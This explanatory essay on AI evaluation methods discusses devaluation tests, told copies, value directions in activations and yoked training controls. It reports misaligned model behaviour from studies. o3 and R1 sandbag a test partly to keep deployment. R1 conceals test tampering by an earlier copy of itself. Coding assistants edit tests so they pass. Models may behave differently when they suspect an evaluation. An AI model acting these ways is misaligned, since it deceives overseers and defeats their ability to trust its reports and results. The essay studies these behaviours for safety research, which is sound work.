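### Did the model believe it, and did it suspect a test?

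To check that the devaluation worked, researchers can give the model the same information in a separate conversation and let it choose between working for a passing result and doing something else. This corresponds to offering a rat the food after the test. If the model still chooses to work for the passing result, the devaluation failed, and persistence in the main test is not evidence of habit.

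Asking the model what it values is less reliable. In another of Singh and colleagues' experiments, the model Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email to investors and discovered that the company was helping a government monitor an ethnic minority. It often warned the investors. Its explanations mentioned protecting investors more often than ethics, but removing the ethical problem reduced the warnings about three times as much as any other single change.

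Models can also judge the same kind of behavior differently depending on whose it appears to be. When Singh and colleagues asked Kimi K2 Thinking whether its reading of the secret number had been legitimate, it answered yes 80% of the time, but it never answered yes when they presented the same kind of behavior as someone else's.

It is harder to check whether the model suspects a test. Anthropic warns that a model may behave differently if it recognizes an evaluation. Singh and colleagues distinguish noticing that a situation seems artificial from working out what the experimenter is measuring. In fewer than 10% of the email runs, Kimi K2.5 mentioned that it might be in a test, and it warned investors about as often in those runs as in the rest.

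A model can suspect it is being tested without writing that down, and written suspicions can be hard to interpret. OpenAI found that by the end of one reinforcement learning run, a model's reasoning about its situation had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it believed it was in an evaluation.

Suspicion would do relatively little harm to a devaluation test if it were equal in every condition, because it would affect both sides of the comparison. A strange devaluation message that made only one group suspicious would be a bigger problem, so researchers should report signs of suspicion separately for each of the four conditions.

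### Did o3 want to be deployed?

A statement about consequences can also work as an instruction, and the two are hard to separate. One example is a dispute about *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test, by OpenAI's o3. In the test, a model is given arithmetic problems and finds a document saying that if it scores above 50%, the developers won't deploy it and will remove its knowledge of arithmetic. In Singh and colleagues' version, DeepSeek R1 sandbagged 60.5% of the time and o3 31.6%.

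The models might have been trying to avoid the consequences, or to follow what they took to be the user's wish for a low score. R1's written reasoning was full of confusion about what the user wanted, so Singh and colleagues tried to make this clearer without telling the models to do their best. In one version, they removed a sentence about finding out whether the model could be deployed, made the document longer, and marked the passage about consequences as meant only for developers. In another, they moved the passage into a record of deleted text, with a note that the policy still applied but models shouldn't see it.

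Sandbagging fell to 4.2% in R1 and to zero in o3. Singh and colleagues concluded that confusion explained nearly all of the sandbagging in both models. They were less confident about o3 because they couldn't read its full reasoning.

One of the researchers behind an earlier study of o3 objected that enough changes to a prompt can make almost any misbehavior disappear. In that study's data, o3 still did worse on purpose when the prompt didn't mention deployment, with an accuracy gap of 10.6 percentage points under the shortest prompt. The gap was not statistically significant when a high score had some other consequence, such as losing points or updating a spreadsheet.

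Singh and colleagues accepted that these data resolved their main criticism of the earlier study, and that they had worded their conclusion about o3 too strongly. They still defended their changes, which they had developed on R1 and applied to o3 without adjustment, as targeted attempts to remove confusion.

I think the data on different consequences are better evidence about o3, because they come closer to a devaluation test. A model that only misunderstood the document's format should have sandbagged whatever the consequence was. These results favor the view that o3 was partly trying to avoid losing deployment or its abilities, though they don't show how large a part that played. The case for confusion is stronger for R1, but Singh and colleagues had not tried the other consequences on it.

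For the coding assistant, researchers should vary what happens after a pass while keeping the instructions the same. They could also include a message that makes passing worthless but explicitly asks the assistant to carry on as usual. An assistant that stopped only when a message seemed to discourage editing would be following instructions.

### When an action has several motives

*Model incrimination* means finding out whether a bad motive caused a model's worrying behavior. Singh and colleagues mainly do this by changing one part of a situation and seeing whether the behavior changes. This often works, but it can also make goal-driven behavior look like a habit.

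In the email experiment, Kimi K2.5 warned investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical problem lowered this to 35%. The model also responded to legal problems and the risk to investors, and when the researchers removed several such reasons together, the rate fell to about 3%. Someone who removed only the ethical problem, thinking ethics was the only motive, might have mistaken the remaining warnings for habit.

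Some motives had little visible effect until others were removed. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the warning rate only from 65% to 59% in the original version. After the researchers removed most of the other reasons for a warning, the same change lowered it from 19% to 3%. A coding assistant might similarly edit tests both to make them pass and to please the user, so making passing worthless would remove only one of its reasons.

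A model can also persist to be consistent with itself. R1 found a note, supposedly from an earlier copy of itself, explaining that the copy had made a test too easy so that nobody could use the results to develop weapons. When asked whether it had seen anything suspicious, R1 hid the tampering 46.9% of the time, compared with only 7.4% when a human whistleblower had tampered with the test for the same reason. In its reasoning, R1 often wrote that it was the same model and should therefore act consistently.

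A model could continue its earlier actions because they are in its context, even if they no longer serve any purpose. Removing those actions from the context before a devaluation test, or attributing them to another agent, would help rule this out.

Researchers can automate much of this work. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that searches for unexpected behavior and tries to explain it. It collects 30 responses to each prompt, and an AI investigator picks out odd ones. The investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each, changing the prompt and measuring how often the behavior recurs. Another model judges whether the results support the explanation. One explanation was that misleading parameter names had caused a coding error.

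Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results to evaluate tools that read a model's internal activity. They asked AI agents to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter a behavior. Agents with the tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The tools' output usually described both the behavior and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

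After training on these experiments, two Qwen models got better at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect their own behavior, including on kinds of prompts they had not been trained on. A system like CHIVE could generate many devaluation messages and identify which ones a model responds to, but someone would still have to decide whether a message changed the value of the outcome or something else.

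### A copy that has only read about the training

A model that seems to have formed a habit may only be reproducing descriptions of habits from the text it learned from. Schulz and Scheuber propose checking this with a *told copy*, which is the model from before the training, given the training examples or a description of them in its context.

The researchers would give one copy of the model a description of the brief training history and another copy a description of the long one, then devalue the outcome for both. If the copy that read about the long history persists and the other stops, a description is enough to produce the effect, and the experiment can't show that reward created a habit. If both of these copies stop but the model that actually had the long training persists, training added something that the description didn't.

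This works only if the told copy can use such a description, which the researchers should check on a separate task. A small model might ignore a long history because it can't make sense of it. Schulz and Scheuber also point out that reading about training may have different effects from going through it, so it is fairly weak evidence if the told copy doesn't show the habit.

When text in the prompt causes the change, another check is to give the prompt to models from other developers and have them predict the result. Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a study in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after stories about trauma and fell after relaxation exercises. Three models correctly predicted the direction and size of both changes, so we can't tell from the scores whether GPT-4 was in an anxiety-like state or was continuing familiar text.

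The same could happen with devaluation, because a model that knows the psychology literature might predict more persistence after longer training. This is why Schulz and Scheuber emphasize silencing so heavily. The prompt is the same before and after silencing, so nothing in it could lead the model to act out the expected change. They reviewed 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them. None of the studies on models trained on text used a told copy or a forecast.

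Comparing the trained model with a copy that was only told about the training also can't rule out that reward strengthened a character the model already knew from text. For a developer, persistence learned from stories may be as much of a problem as persistence learned from reward, because the assistant edits the tests in either case.

### Reading value inside the network

If researchers could read how much a model values an outcome from its internal activity, they could check a devaluation without relying on its text output. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a possible measure in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*. Their models moved through a maze described in text. At some point, a wind carried the model to a square worth either 15 or −15 points, and in half of the runs the model had this information in advance.

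The researchers looked for a *direction*, a pattern in the network's activity that differs between good and bad outcomes. A direction they found using numerical scores also worked well when the same scores appeared in a sentence. But a direction found in runs with advance warning kept only 24% to 55% of its accuracy above chance in runs without warning, even though the models received the same numerical score in both.

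The reading therefore depended on how the model had learned about the outcome, as well as on whether the outcome was good. This matters for devaluation because a model can learn that an outcome is worthless in very different ways, such as from a message in the prompt or from a separate phase of training, and a measure that works for one may fail for the other.

The main model, Qwen3-4B, also did not seem to rely much on this direction when it chose its moves. Adding activity along the direction changed 3.8% of its actions, compared with at most 1% for random directions of the same strength. Warning the model about a bad outcome changed about 41% of its actions. When the researchers removed the direction, the difference between the model's responses to good and bad warnings shrank only from 0.313 to 0.303 on their scale. Being able to steer a model with a direction is not enough to show that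 the model normally uses it.

After reinforcement learning in the maze, removing the direction at three places in the network reduced the difference between good and bad warnings by 19%, compared with 2% before this training. The direction also became much better at predicting the reward still to come. These results suggest that training by reward can make a model's choices depend more on something like value, but they come from a single training run.

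*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes testing whether a similar direction works as a reward signal. Researchers would let a model explore a maze containing gold and mold, and push its activity in the good or bad direction after each move, without any other reward. If the signal works, the model should get better at the maze. The researchers would then reverse the pushes, so that gold came with the bad signal and mold with the good one. For a devaluation test, they would have to do this while the model was not performing the actions that earn gold.

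### Separating reward from training

Long training changes a model in ways unrelated to habit, and these changes may make a long-trained copy respond differently to devaluation. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how strong such effects can be and suggests a control.

Schulz trained pairs of copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, on a game with two buttons. One copy usually earned a reward for pressing B and then A. Its twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it pressed. Psychologists call such a twin *yoked*, after experiments in which one animal controlled the shocks that both received.

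Both copies then learned a new task with an empty context. The copy that had controlled its rewards learned faster in all eight pairs, averaging 4.0 percentage points more expected reward. Copies without any reward learning did about as well as the yoked ones, so the gap seems to come more from the benefit of control than from any harm caused by lacking it.

But the copies had practiced very different answers. Those in control pressed B and then A in 4,039 of 4,096 games, while their twins did so in only 634. In a second experiment, Schulz wrote the answers in advance, so that both copies trained on the same ones and got the same number of rewards. For one copy, the rewards followed a particular answer, and for the other they came at random. The first copy again learned a new task faster, this time in all 16 pairs.

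A devaluation test that uses further training could give distorted results if briefly trained and long-trained copies of the model learn at different speeds. The same number of updates may devalue the outcome thoroughly for one copy and only partly for the other. The slower copy would then keep pursuing the outcome because it still valued it. Researchers should continue the devaluation phase until both copies refuse the outcome equally often.

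Researchers could also add a copy that takes the same actions as the long-trained one and receives as many rewards, but with the rewards given at random. If this copy became just as insensitive to the outcome's value, the cause would be something about long training in general rather than the link between action and reward. Schulz's experiments used very simple games and models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and did not include a told copy, so the size of the effect in a large coding assistant is unknown.
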